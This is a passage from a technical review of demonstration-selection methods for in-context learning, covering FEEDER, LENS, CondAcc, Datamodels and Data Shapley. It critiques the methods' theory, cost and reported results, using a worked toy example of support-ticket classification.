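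For the four-message pool, the list is a, a2 and c. The algorithm finds that it can remove a and c together, or a2 and c together, but not a and a2 together. It deletes one of the first two pairs and returns either {a2, b} or {a, b}.

This is a useful answer, but it is not a FEEDER set, because the pool has none. The paper's second proposition, that the output is always sufficient and necessary in the formal sense, is therefore false. The error in the proof is the assumption that any example that can be removed on its own must end up in the deleted group. Either a or a2 can be removed on its own, but one of them has to stay. If adding demonstrations never does harm, the all-pairs algorithm does return an inclusion-minimal sufficient set, which is probably what a user would want for most purposes.

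The algorithm again relies on monotonicity, this time for removal. Jin and colleagues assume that if unplugging some examples spoils an answer, unplugging those and others as well will also spoil one. A harmful example breaks this assumption, and the all-pairs algorithm then fails in the same ways as simple deletion. It keeps both the harmful c and the e that cancels it, because neither gets onto the list, and it cannot start if the full pool produces a wrong answer.

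It takes too many model calls for ordinary pools anyway. With 1,000 examples, making the list alone takes 1,000 removals, each checked on 1,000 inputs. That is a million calls, each with 999 demonstrations in the prompt. If every example made the list, checking pairs in the first round would add nearly 500 million more calls. The number of groups can also grow from round to round. If 20 listed examples can all be removed together, the first round produces 190 groups of two, and the second produces 5,985 groups of three or four.

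The faster algorithm uses each group in only one pair per round. It deletes the removable group it finds, starts again with what is left, and stops when it finds at most one more example to delete. But as printed, it checks only the inputs of the examples that remain. With the double charge, the late refund and the returned parcel, the first pass might delete the parcel because the refund covers it. The second pass checks only the other two and deletes the refund because the double charge covers it. The algorithm then returns the double charge alone, without having checked whether the model can still code the parcel. Checking every input in the original pool on each pass would fix this but take more computation.

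Since neither algorithm can run on a full training set, Jin and colleagues offer a compromise for individual prompts. After the selector retrieves n demonstrations for a query, one pass of the faster algorithm removes the unnecessary ones, and the selector fetches replacements. Necessity is then relative to the retrieved demonstrations. The test is whether the model still answers those demonstrations' own inputs correctly, so a demonstration could pass or fail without having any effect on the query. Jin and colleagues describe no further check on the replacements.

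This version also loses part of the advantage of pre-selection, because the checks depend on what the selector retrieved. With five demonstrations, the first step alone requires five removals, each checked on five inputs, which adds 25 calls for a query that would otherwise need one. The main experiments use only the tree search, with a single round and a single run. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that every example it keeps is necessary.

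## FEEDER's experimental results

Jin and colleagues tested FEEDER by having an existing selector choose demonstrations from the full training set, then from only the FEEDER subset, and comparing the model's accuracy on test queries. The prompts had one, two, five or ten demonstrations in both conditions, so the subset changed which demonstrations the selector could choose but not how many the model saw.

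The experiments used six selectors. One picks examples at random, one picks the examples most similar to the query, and one, called "diversity", picks similar examples but avoids those that resemble ones it has already picked. The other three rely on uncertainty, on clustering, and on latent variables that a language model learns.

Six of the nine tasks are text classification: SST-2 and SST-5 (the sentiment of film reviews, on two and five levels), FPB (the sentiment of financial news), SUBJ (whether a sentence is subjective or objective), COLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and TREC (what type of answer a question asks for). The other three are GSM8K (school maths problems), SMCALFlow (turning requests into small programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Jin and colleagues say they follow the official training and test splits, though GPQA was released without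 a training set.

The eight models range from a GPT-2 with 335 million parameters to Qwen-2.5 with 32 billion, and the newest date from 2024. The experiments tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters on all the classification tasks, but tested Qwen-2.5 only on GSM8K and GPQA. Each score is an average over eight random seeds and five orders of the demonstrations. The in-context results include no zero-shot scores.

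### How much smaller the pool became

Jin and colleagues put the reduction at half in the conference abstract but at over 20% in another version. The paper plots subset sizes for a few combinations of model and task but never tabulates them, so it reports most accuracy results without the size of the subset used.

A 20% reduction is not impressive, because this algorithm would discard more than that on average even if the model guessed at random between two labels.

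Jin and colleagues measure how long the search for the subset takes, but not how much time the selectors save by using the smaller pool. A similarity selector has fewer examples to compare with each query, but the prompt has as many demonstrations as before, so the model needs about the same amount of computation.

### Accuracy with the smaller pool

These results show the range. The figures in brackets are the reported spread across runs.

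| Model | Task | Selector | Shots | Full pool, % | FEEDER subset, % | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-neo 1.3B | COLA | random | 2 | 30.7 (3.1) | 59.3 (3.7) | +28.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | SST-2 | similarity | 10 | 76.3 (0.1) | 87.1 (2.2) | +10.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | COLA | similarity | 5 | 67.2 (1.8) | 77.6 (2.5) | +10.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | GSM8K | similarity | 10 | 84.42 (3.24) | 85.79 (3.56) | +1.37 |
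| Qwen-2.5 32B | GPQA | similarity | 10 | 46.85 (1.04) | 47.80 (4.52) | +0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | GSM8K | similarity | 10 | 90.41 (0.63) | 91.23 (3.45) | +0.82 |
| Gemma-2 2B | FPB | random | 2 | 59.2 (5.9) | 55.4 (2.4) | −3.8 |
| GPT-2 335M | TREC | random | 10 | 53.0 (5.2) | 44.6 (2.8) | −8.4 |

The classification tables contain 396 distinct comparisons using the random, similarity and diversity selectors. FEEDER raised accuracy in 354 of them, lowered it in 40 and left it unchanged in two. The comparisons are not independent, because the selectors share subsets and test sets. The typical gain is much smaller than the largest ones. With ten shots chosen by similarity, the median gain over the 36 pairs of model and task was 2.6 points.

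Many of the largest gains were on COLA, and they may not all reflect better judgement of grammar. With ten shots chosen by similarity from the full pool, five of the six models scored between 52.5% and 60.3%. With shots chosen from the subset, the same five scored between 67.5% and 68.8%, even though they ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2. About 70% of COLA's sentences are labelled acceptable, so a model that called every sentence acceptable would do about as well. The subset might have pushed the models towards that more common answer.

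For Qwen-2.5, the largest model, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.8. Whether gains this small are meaningful depends on how much scores vary between runs. Jin and colleagues label the bracketed figures "variance", but they could be standard deviations. Gemma-2 gained 10.4 points on COLA, where two runs would typically differ by about 2 points if the figures are variances and 3 if they are standard deviations, so this gain is well outside the spread on either reading. Qwen-2.5 gained 0.82 points on GSM8K, where the typical difference would be 2.0 or 3.5 points, respectively. An average over 40 runs is more precise than a single run, but runs that only reorder the same demonstrations are not independent trials, and the paper reports no significance tests. The small gains could be real, but the evidence for them is weak.

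With the similarity selector, the spread for most models was between 0.1 and 0.4 on the full pool and above 1 on the subset. The larger spread on the subset would make sense if each seed produced a new subset from new random pairs, but Jin and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

They also point out that similarity selection from the subset often beats more elaborate selection from the full pool. That is not hard to do, since similarity already beat diversity on the full pool in 16 of the 27 comparisons with two or more shots for Gemma-2, Llama-2 and the 6-billion-parameter model that they call GPT-3. Shu and Du (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Demonstration Selection Algorithms for In-Context Learning*, likewise found that some sophisticated selectors struggled to beat random choice in certain scenarios.

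The gains fit poorly with FEEDER's own theory. If the discarded examples were redundant, removing them should leave accuracy about the same. A similarity selector limited to the subset also has to replace some of the nearest examples with more distant ones, so a gain means that the more distant examples worked better. One possible reason is that when only one of a pair's two checks succeeds, the search keeps the demonstration that led to a right answer. This is a crude, single-trial test of usefulness, and it could improve a pool without making it sufficient or minimal.

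### Random subsets and duplicated pools

A smaller pool might help for reasons unrelated to how FEEDER chooses it. The right control is a random subset of the same size, which Jin and colleagues tried with GPT-neo on three tasks. In a separate test, they duplicated the whole training set to see how redundancy affected each method. The table shows accuracy with five shots chosen by similarity.

| Pool | SST-2, % | SST-5, % | COLA, % |
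|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80.8 | 29.2 | 55.9 |
| Random subset | 77.6 | 25.5 | 50.2 |
| FEEDER subset | 82.9 | 30.2 | 67.2 |
| Full, duplicated | 75.3 | 23.5 | 51.2 |
| FEEDER subset of the duplicated pool | 80.0 | 29.4 | 65.0 |

The FEEDER subset beat the random subset in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered two and five shots and three selectors. Taken at face value, this is the paper's best evidence that the choice of examples matters, not just the size of the pool.

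But the control's scores are unexpectedly low. When the random selector draws from a random subset, every example in the full pool still has the same overall chance of reaching the prompt. With thousands of examples in the pool, average accuracy should hardly change, but it fell in all six comparisons, by 2.4 to 6.2 points. If something in the setup lowered the control's scores, FEEDER's measured advantage over it is too large.

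The duplicated pool has the same problem. If a pool of 8,000 examples is copied once, only about one in 1,600 random five-shot prompts will contain both copies of an example, so duplication should have almost no effect on the random selector. Yet its accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 5.7 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to duplicates in the prompt, but with random selection from a pool of this size, duplicates are too rare to explain it.

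That explanation fits the similarity selector better, because two identical examples are equally similar to the query. Across the three tasks at two and five shots, duplication lowered this selector's average score by 4.8 points on the full pool and 1.8 on the FEEDER subset. With two shots from the duplicated pool, the selector should usually pick the same example twice, yet GPT-neo scored 78.4% on SST-2 in that condition and only 33.8% with one demonstration from the original pool. Repeating an example might make the format clearer to the model, but a 44.6-point difference needs more explanation than the paper gives.

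The default search isn't well suited to removing duplicates because it compares each example with only one other, so it would rarely compare an example with its copy.

### Necessity checks and deeper searches

Jin and colleagues also tried the variant that adds necessity checks for each query. With GPT-neo on the same three tasks, this raised accuracy in 14 of 18 comparisons and lowered it in four. The average gain was 0.3 points and the largest was 1.0, which is small given the extra model calls needed for every query.

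The necessity checks helped somewhat more on the duplicated pool. With the similarity selector, duplication lowered the variant's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary FEEDER subset, as expected if the checks remove some of the copies.

The small effect on the original pool has at least two possible explanations. Redundancy among a handful of demonstrations may do little harm, so necessity would affect a set's size but not its accuracy. Or the test may measure the wrong thing, since it checks whether the model still answers the demonstrations' own inputs correctly, not whether it answers the query. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

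Increasing the number of runs R or rounds K shrinks the subset and makes accuracy rise and then fall, with a steadier pattern for K. Jin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the quality and quantity of data. They are inconsistent about how much these settings matter, saying in one place that R has "minimal impact" and in another that more runs or rounds can significantly improve performance.

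The eventual fall in accuracy matters for the claim of sufficiency. According to the paper's proposition, the surviving subset remains sufficient for the whole pool however often the search runs. A deeper search should then reduce accuracy only slightly, unless the pool represents the test queries badly or the selector fails to retrieve the right examples. A simpler explanation is that deeper searches discard useful examples. None of the experiments tests sufficiency directly.

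### Using a subset chosen by another model

If an example's usefulness depends on the model, a subset should work best for the model that chose it. Jin and colleagues tested this with GPT-neo on COLA, using subsets chosen by the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, the 6-billion-parameter "GPT-3" and GPT-neo itself. These are the scores with the similarity selector.

| Shots | Full pool, % | Chosen by GPT-2, % | Chosen by "GPT-3", % | Chosen by GPT-neo, % |
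|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 57.8 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 58.1 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 68.8 |

GPT-neo did best with its own subset, which supports tailoring the subset to the model. It also did better with the larger model's subset than with the smaller model's, which weakens the case for saving computation by having a small model choose for a large one. Jin and colleagues conclude that a small model's subset still improves on the full pool. But at two shots, GPT-neo scored 49.7% with GPT-2's subset, 5.8 points lower than with the full pool and close to the 48.8% it scored with a random subset. At five shots, it scored 58.1% with GPT-2's subset and 50.2% with a random one.

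This result covers one receiving model on one task, and the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-neo is small compared with the gap between an 8-billion-parameter model and a frontier model. It leaves open whether subsets transfer between strong models, which might have more useful examples in common.

Jin and colleagues compared models more closely on a single fact, which telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The correct answer is the Very Large Telescope, but Google's Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope, and GPT-3.5-turbo named Hubble until the researchers gave it the correct answer. They then tried five statements from GPT-3.5-turbo on GPT-J, which needed the first or fifth, and on three models from the main experiments.

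In the FEEDER paper's results, GPT-neo answered correctly with any statement except the first, and the smaller GPT-2 with any except the fourth. The larger GPT-2 failed with all five, so a statement that worked for one model did not always work for a larger one. The wording may matter too, since the fourth statement, for example, mentions the discovery of a planet but no pictures. But GPT-J also failed with the second, which directly credits the telescope with the first photographs.

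The count depends on strict marking. With the first statement, GPT-neo and the larger GPT-2 both ended their answers with "The Very Large Telescope", after an irrelevant sentence about when it was built, and Jin and colleagues marked both wrong. The two answers are identical, which is odd for two different models and may be a copying error. The statements are also bare facts instead of worked examples, and each model answered each prompt only once. The case illustrates that sufficiency can depend on the model, but not how often it does.

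### Repeated and inconsistent figures

Several tables contain figures that separate experiments would be unlikely to produce. In the main classification table, seven of the 36 FEEDER results are identical for "GPT-3" and Llama-2, in both average and spread. One of the seven is an expected repeat, because the similarity and diversity selectors pick the same example when there is only one shot. The other six include the random selector's five-shot result on SUBJ, which is 53.7 (3.8) for both models. None of the full-pool results match across the two models in this way.

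A clearer problem concerns the other three selectors. Jin and colleagues report the ten-shot, full-pool results for "GPT-3" in two appendix tables, one for SUBJ, SST-2 and COLA and the other for FPB, SST-5 and TREC. All nine spreads are the same in both tables, and each average differs from its counterpart by exactly 10, 20 or 40 points:

| Selector | SUBJ, % | FPB, % | SST-2, % | SST-5, % | COLA, % | TREC, % |
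|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 88.3 (4.8) | 78.3 (4.8) | 80.5 (3.8) | 40.5 (3.8) | 58.4 (4.2) | 78.4 (4.2) |
| Clustering | 90.7 (3.8) | 80.7 (3.8) | 78.8 (3.9) | 38.8 (3.9) | 62.1 (3.6) | 72.1 (3.6) |
| Latent | 91.3 (4.1) | 81.3 (4.1) | 76.8 (4.1) | 36.8 (4.1) | 61.5 (4.5) | 71.5 (4.5) |

These are different tasks with different numbers of labels, so chance is not a plausible explanation. All nine spreads also match at five shots, where seven of the nine averages differ by exactly 10 or 40. Similarly, on GSM8K, Gemma-2's full-pool scores are exactly 1.00 point higher with the clustering selector than with the similarity selector at two, five and ten shots, and 1.01 points higher at one shot.

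GPT-neo's COLA results disagree between tables. With randomly chosen demonstrations from its own subset, its scores at two, five and ten shots are 59.3%, 58.7% and 59.8% in one table but 69.3%, 68.7% and 69.8% in the table that compares subsets chosen by different models. The spreads are the same in both tables. The lower scores are probably correct, at least at two and five shots, because they reappear in two other tables. Using them affects the argument about tailoring, because the subset chosen by "GPT-3" gave 60.6% at ten shots, which is well below 69.8% but slightly above 59.8%.

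One result is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. With one randomly chosen demonstration, the smallest GPT-2 scored 19.4% on TREC when the demonstration came from the full pool and 37.4% when it came from the FEEDER subset. The full pool consists of the examples FEEDER kept and those it discarded, so its score should be a weighted average of the two groups' scores. The default search always keeps at least half of the pool. If it kept exactly half, the discarded examples would have to average 1.4% accuracy, while guessing among TREC's six answers would score about 17%. If it kept 52%, their accuracy would have to be negative. Luck in the draws could account for some of this, since eight seeds may mean only eight different demonstrations, but a mistake in one of the two figures seems more likely.

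The tables do not show how these patterns arose, though copying and editing mistakes are possible. The problems make the exact sizes of the gains and some of the full-pool baselines unreliable, but they do not prove that FEEDER has no benefit. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 but links to no code for checking the figures. A useful replication would use a recent model, report its zero-shot score, and compare the FEEDER subset with several random subsets of the same size.

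## Support examples found by LENS

In 2023, two years before FEEDER, Li and Qiu introduced LENS (from "filter, then search"), a method for finding one short prompt that could represent a whole training set. It returns a single ordered list of demonstrations, usually eight, which the model uses for every query. Li and Qiu call these demonstrations "support examples", after the support vectors that fix the boundary in a support vector machine. LENS chooses all the demonstrations and their order in advance, whereas FEEDER leaves a smaller pool for a selector to choose from.

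LENS first scores examples individually and discards most of them, then searches for a good combination of those that remain.

### InfoScore

The first stage measures how much one demonstration helps the model with other training examples. Let e be a demonstration with input x and label y, and e′ another example with input x′ and label y′. The score, called InfoScore, is:

```
c(e, e′) = p(y′ | x, y, x′) − p(y′ | x′)
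I(e, D)  = sum of c(e, e′) over every e′ in D
```

The first line is the probability the model assigns to the correct label with e in the prompt, minus the probability it assigns with no demonstration. The second line sums these differences over the training set D.

We return to the shop's four demonstrations (a and a2 for billing, b for faults, c for junk) and score them on one message of each kind. The figures are invented.

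| Demonstration | p(correct), billing | p(correct), fault | p(correct), junk | InfoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| a | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60 |
| a2 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.65 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.60 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.05 + 0.60 + 0 = 0.55 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 0 |

FEEDER's pairwise test records only whether the model's answer is right. InfoScore also registers harm, such as the small loss that demonstration a causes on the fault report, and it adds nothing for junk that the model already recognised. But a high InfoScore doesn't mean any answer has changed. A demonstration that raises the correct label from 10% to 40% on ten messages scores 3.0, even if a wrong label is still the most likely on all ten. Another that corrects two answers by raising the correct label from 45% to 55% scores only 0.2.

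### Progressive filtering

Scoring every example against every other takes too many model calls, about 48 million for the 6,921 training examples in SST-2, the two-way film-review task. LENS instead scores all the examples against a small random "score set", keeps the best fraction 1/ρ, enlarges the score set by a factor of ρ, and repeats. This removes poor examples early and assesses the remaining ones more carefully.

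For SST-2, Li and Qiu set ρ to 2, start with a score set of 14 and stop at 500 examples. Following their description, the rounds work out roughly like this:

| Round | Examples scored | Score set | Model calls | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,921 | 14 | 97,000 | 3,460 |
| 2 | 3,460 | 28 | 97,000 | 1,730 |
| 3 | 1,730 | 56 | 97,000 | 865 |
| 4 | 865 | 112 | 97,000 | 500 |

The total is about 388,000 calls, less than 1% of the full computation. Most of the saving comes from sampling the score set, since scoring all 6,921 examples against the final 112 would take only about twice as many calls. Li and Qiu report about 10,000 forward passes, which fits these numbers only if each pass handles many prompts at once. The saving reduces accuracy, because the first round discards half of the training set based on 14 examples.

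### Diversity-guided search

The individual scores are a poor guide to a good combination. In the shop, the two best demonstrations are a and a2, but together they leave the model without the code R2. LENS therefore adds a penalty for similarity when it considers adding e to a partial list E′:

```
s(e, E′) = I(e, S) − λ · sum of sim(f(e), f(e′)) over every e′ in E′
```

S is the final score set, and f(e) lists e's effect c on each example in S. Two demonstrations therefore count as similar if they help with the same inputs, regardless of their wording. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

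Suppose a is already in the list and λ is 1. The cosine similarity between f(a) and f(a2) is almost exactly 1, so a2's score falls from 0.60 to −0.40. The similarity between f(a) and f(b) is −0.15, so b's score rises from 0.55 to 0.70. c's score stays at 0, so LENS picks b.

The search starts with eight ordered lists that an optimisation program builds to have high total scores. In each round, LENS makes eight variants of every list. For some it replaces a random demonstration with the candidate that has the highest s, and for the others it shuffles the order. It then runs all 64 variants on 100 validation examples and keeps the eight most accurate. After ten rounds, which take 64,000 calls, LENS returns the best list. Choosing the replacements needs no new calls because the filtering stage has already computed every c.

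Unlike FEEDER's default search, LENS tests whole prompts, so it doesn't have to assume that a demonstration that works alone will also work alongside others. Its standard of sufficiency is looser, though, because it searches for the list with the highest average accuracy on a sample and doesn't require that list to reach a threshold.

LENS doesn't check whether every demonstration it selects is necessary. Li and Qiu fix the length of the list in advance, and the search replaces demonstrations without trying a shorter list, so LENS would return all eight even if three of them were enough. The similarity penalty discourages redundancy, but it relies on the effect each demonstration has when it is the only one in the prompt.

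### Results on GPT-2

Li and Qiu ran their main experiments on GPT2-L with eight text classification datasets, covering sentiment, subjectivity and topic. The prompts had eight demonstrations for most tasks, ten for SST-5 and twelve for TREC. DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, had only four because its texts are long, so no prompt could show every label. Each score is the average of 40 runs, from four prompt templates with ten random seeds each. The second column gives results with calibration, which corrects for the model's bias towards particular labels.

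| Demonstrations | Mean accuracy, % | With calibration, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 50.7 |
| Random | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| Facility Location, the best coreset method | 49.6 | 57.7 |
| Best of 640 random prompts on 100 validation examples | 50.1 | 51.6 |
| LENS | 69.8 | 73.3 |

LENS scored higher than every other method, including zero-shot prompting, on all eight datasets. Without calibration, random demonstrations did slightly worse on average than none.

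The most demanding baseline, the best of 100 random prompts on 1,000 validation examples, looks too weak. On MR, another set of film reviews, the prompts Li and Qiu selected this way averaged 57.7% on the test set, while ordinary random prompts averaged 59.5%. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error in a prompt's accuracy is usually within about three points, so the best of 100 should rarely be worse than average. Li and Qiu attribute the result to the instability of in-context learning, but their own search relies on a validation set of only 100 examples. They also say the baselines use about as much computation as LENS, but the number of calls matches only LENS's search stage and leaves out the filtering.

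### Coreset methods built for training

Li and Qiu also tested 13 coreset methods. Some pick examples that the model is unsure about or often forgets during training. Others look for a subset that covers the data well, or one whose gradients (the directions in which training would push the weights) resemble those of the full set. Li and Qiu fine-tuned GPT2-L for five passes through each dataset to get the measurements these methods need.

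Seven of the 13 methods did worse on average than random selection, and ten did worse when calibration was used. Li and Qiu conclude that in-context learning needs its own selection methods, because it involves no gradients or parameter updates. The results support this conclusion for the methods as they ran them, but a prompt of about eight examples is a hard test for methods that usually select far more. Two of the methods, CRAIG and GradMatch, also assign a weight to each example, and Li and Qiu had to drop these weights.

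Later work suggests gradients can still be useful. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used trainable embeddings in place of the demonstrations. They recorded the gradient each training example produced on those embeddings, then chose a set whose average gradient was close to that of the whole training set. With 4 to 128 demonstrations on nine datasets, their sets beat random ones by an average of 4% on Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and by around 2% on five closed-source models. They did not compare their method with LENS.

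### What the ablations support

Filtering alone improved accuracy moderately. On SUBJ, the subjectivity task, accuracy was 55.0% with random demonstrations, 65.8% with random demonstrations from the examples that passed the filter, and 86.4% with the full method. On AGNews, which covers news topics, the corresponding scores were 33.6%, 47.8% and 77.9%. When Li and Qiu reversed the filter and kept the lowest-scoring examples, accuracy fell below random selection on both tasks, so InfoScore carries some information about an example's usefulness.

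The choice of combination mattered more. Across SST-2, SUBJ and TREC, accuracy averaged 77.3% with λ, the strength of the similarity penalty, set to 1, but 57.8% with λ at 0. It's unclear what the lower figure measures, because the table labels it as a search without the penalty, while the text seems to describe it as the result of removing the second stage altogether. On either reading, the demonstrations with the best individual scores made a much worse prompt than a more varied set. Setting λ to 0.5 or 2 instead of 1 made little difference, with accuracies of 76.9% and 77.2%.

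Keeping one list at each step instead of eight reduced the average from 77.2% to 67.2%. Most of the loss was on SUBJ and TREC, which fits Li and Qiu's explanation that a narrow search gets stuck on a mediocre combination.

### Order, labels and transfer

To test the effect of order, Li and Qiu took four LENS sets and four random sets for each of four tasks and ran each set in eight random orders. Accuracy varied much less across orders for the LENS sets than for the random sets. Most orders of a LENS set were about as accurate as the one the search had chosen, though a few were no more accurate than guessing.

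Li and Qiu also replaced the demonstrations' labels with random ones. Correct labels mattered a great deal for LENS sets but made little difference for randomly chosen demonstrations. Min and colleagues had reported the same small effect for randomly chosen demonstrations in 2022.

| Task | LENS, correct labels, % | LENS, random labels, % | Random set, correct labels, % | Random set, random labels, % |
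|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.3 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 54.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 82.9 | 69.8 | 73.7 | 71.9 |
| SUBJ | 86.4 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 49.7 |
| AGNews | 77.9 | 47.6 | 33.6 | 32.4 |

A floor effect explains part of the contrast. Random demonstrations on SUBJ scored only five points above chance even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. That doesn't explain the Amazon result, where random demonstrations were well above chance and wrong labels still lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Wrong labels may do less harm when the model learns little from the demonstrations anyway.

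The sets LENS found for GPT2-L also beat random sets on three other models, in all 12 comparisons. Average accuracy over four tasks rose from 52.4% with random sets to 67.6% with LENS sets on the smaller GPT2-M, from 54.6% to 62.0% on the larger GPT2-XL, and from 53.5% to 63.2% on GPT-Neo-2.7B, which had different training data. On GPT2-L, LENS averaged 76.6% on the same tasks. Li and Qiu did not run the search separately for the other models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much accuracy those models lose by using sets found for GPT2-L instead of their own.

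### Later tests on newer models

All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, and many of the scores are low enough that a better prompt could easily raise them. Purohit, V and colleagues (2024), in *EXPLORA*, tested LENS on harder reasoning tasks, using five demonstrations with worked solutions. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), algebra (AquaRat), maths with tables (TabMWP), questions on financial reports (FinQA) and commonsense reasoning (StrategyQA). Their own method, EXPLORA, learns to predict the accuracy of a set from sentence similarities, so it needs fewer model calls.

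| Model and demonstrations | GSM8K, % | AquaRat, % | TabMWP, % | FinQA, % | StrategyQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, none | 67.0 | 49.6 | 57.1 | 47.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, random | 67.8 | 49.8 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, hand-picked | 73.5 | 44.9 | 71.2 | 52.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, LENS | 69.4 | 48.8 | 77.3 | 54.8 | 79.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, EXPLORA | 77.9 | 53.5 | 83.1 | 59.5 | 85.7 |
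| GPT-4o-mini, LENS | 76.2 | 64.6 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, EXPLORA | 93.6 | 69.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 95.1 |

LENS kept its large advantage over random selection only on TabMWP. On the other four tasks, the two methods scored within two points of each other, and random selection scored higher on two of the tasks. The comparison for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, includes no random or zero-shot scores, so it doesn't show whether the LENS examples helped.

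These scores may be unfair to LENS. InfoScore needs the model's output probabilities, so Purohit and colleagues note that LENS cannot run on a black-box model, which returns only text. In a follow-up, *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) explain that their main experiments chose examples on small open models and reused them on larger ones. The follow-up repeats the LENS scores for both GPT models, so those scores probably come from examples chosen on a small open model.

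The follow-up also reports results on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. LENS beat hand-picked demonstrations in six of ten comparisons, but retrieving similar examples for each query beat LENS in all ten. CASE, the new method in that paper, was more accurate than LENS in every comparison and needed between a tenth and a sixth as many model calls.

The coreset result held up better on GPT-3.5-turbo, where Graph Cut did worse than random selection on four of the five tasks. Facility Location, the strongest coreset method on GPT2-L, beat random selection on three tasks but scored 17 points lower on FinQA.

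Purohit and colleagues also read the demonstrations that LENS chose and found some that looked redundant. Two of the five for AquaRat were similar problems about work and time, and two of those for TabMWP asked for the median of a list of numbers. The researchers did not remove either example from a pair and rerun the model, so whether it needed both is untested.

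## Scoring examples with CondAcc and Datamodels

Chang and Jia score an example by how well prompts do when it appears alongside others, whereas LENS scores each demonstration by what it does alone in a prompt. They run the model on tens of thousands of random prompts, record the accuracy of each, and find which examples tend to appear in the more accurate ones. From a pool of 1,000, they keep the 20 examples with the best scores. The result is a smaller pool, as with FEEDER, and any random prompt from it should work well. They compute the scores in two ways, CondAcc and Datamodels.

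### CondAcc

CondAcc, from "conditional accuracy", is a simple average:

```
CondAcc(i) = mean of Acc(Z) over all sampled prompts Z that contain example i
```

Acc(Z) is the model's accuracy on a labelled validation set with prompt Z. Suppose the shop has 15 validation messages (nine billing problems, three faults and three junk messages) and uses two demonstrations per prompt. As before, a and a2 show the billing code, b shows the fault code, and c is a harmless advertisement. There are six possible prompts, ignoring order. With {a, b} or {a2, b}, the model gets all 15 messages right. With {a, a2}, {a, c} or {a2, c}, it misses the faults and gets 12 right. With {b, c}, it misses the billing problems and gets 6 right.

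| Demonstration | Mean correct with it (CondAcc) | Mean correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 11 | +2 |
| a2 | 13 | 11 | +2 |
| b | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| c | 10 | 14 | −4 |

As with LENS's InfoScore, a and a2 score highest, but together they fail on every fault. Chang and Jia avoid this failure by keeping the same number of examples from each class, so b would be kept, though this doesn't prevent redundancy within a class.

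### Datamodels

The second method accounts for the order of the demonstrations and the model's confidence in its answers, both of which CondAcc ignores. It adapts datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022 to predict a model's output from its training data. A datamodel is a surrogate, a model that takes less compute than the one it stands in for.

Chang and Jia fit datamodels for each validation input. The quantity to predict is the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. A positive margin means a right answer. The prediction is a sum:

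```
predicted margin = b0 + w(z1, 1) + w(z2, 2) + ... + w(zK, K)
```

Here w(z, j) is the weight of example z in position j, K is the number of demonstrations and b0 is a constant. Least squares finds the weights that best fit the recorded margins.

For example, suppose a message is about a kettle that won't switch on, and b0 is −0.2. The weight of b is 1.0 in first position and 1.5 in second, and the weight of a is −0.5 in first and −1.0 in second. If a comes first and b second, the predicted margin is −0.2 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0.8. In the opposite order, it is −0.2 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −0.2. A positive margin predicts a right answer and a negative one a wrong answer, so only the first order is predicted to work.

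An example's final score is the number of positive weights it has across all validation inputs and positions. The kettle message adds two to b's score and nothing to a's. Counting discards the size of each effect, but Chang and Jia found that it worked better than averaging the weights.

The sums predict the model's behaviour well. The correlation between predicted and actual margins ranged from 0.84 to 0.96 on 5,000 new prompts per task. However, Chang and Jia fitted separate weights for each sequence of labels in the prompt, such as positive, positive, negative, positive, so no single set of weights had to account for the effect of the label mix, which can be large.

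### The link to Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a team earns among its members. The same formula can divide a model's performance among its training examples, a use known as Data Shapley. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, give the definition for n examples, where u(S) measures how well the set S does. It amounts to this:

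```
φ(i) = (1/n) · sum over s = 0, ..., n − 1 of
       [ mean of u(S with i) − u(S) over all sets S of s other examples ]
```

In the shop, where u(S) is the number of right answers out of 15, b has a Shapley value of 3, for the three faults. Demonstrations a and a2 split the credit for the nine billing problems, so each has a value of 4.5, and c has 0. The values add up to 12, which is the 15 answers the model gets right with all four demonstrations minus the 3 it gets right with none.

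Chang and Jia study prompts of a fixed length K, so they set u to zero for sets of any other size. Most of the terms then vanish. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is the mean accuracy of prompts with the example minus the mean accuracy of prompts without it, as in the last column of the shop's table. If A is the mean accuracy of all prompts and N is the size of the pool, then:

```
mean with i − mean without i = N/(N − K) · (CondAcc(i) − A)
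```

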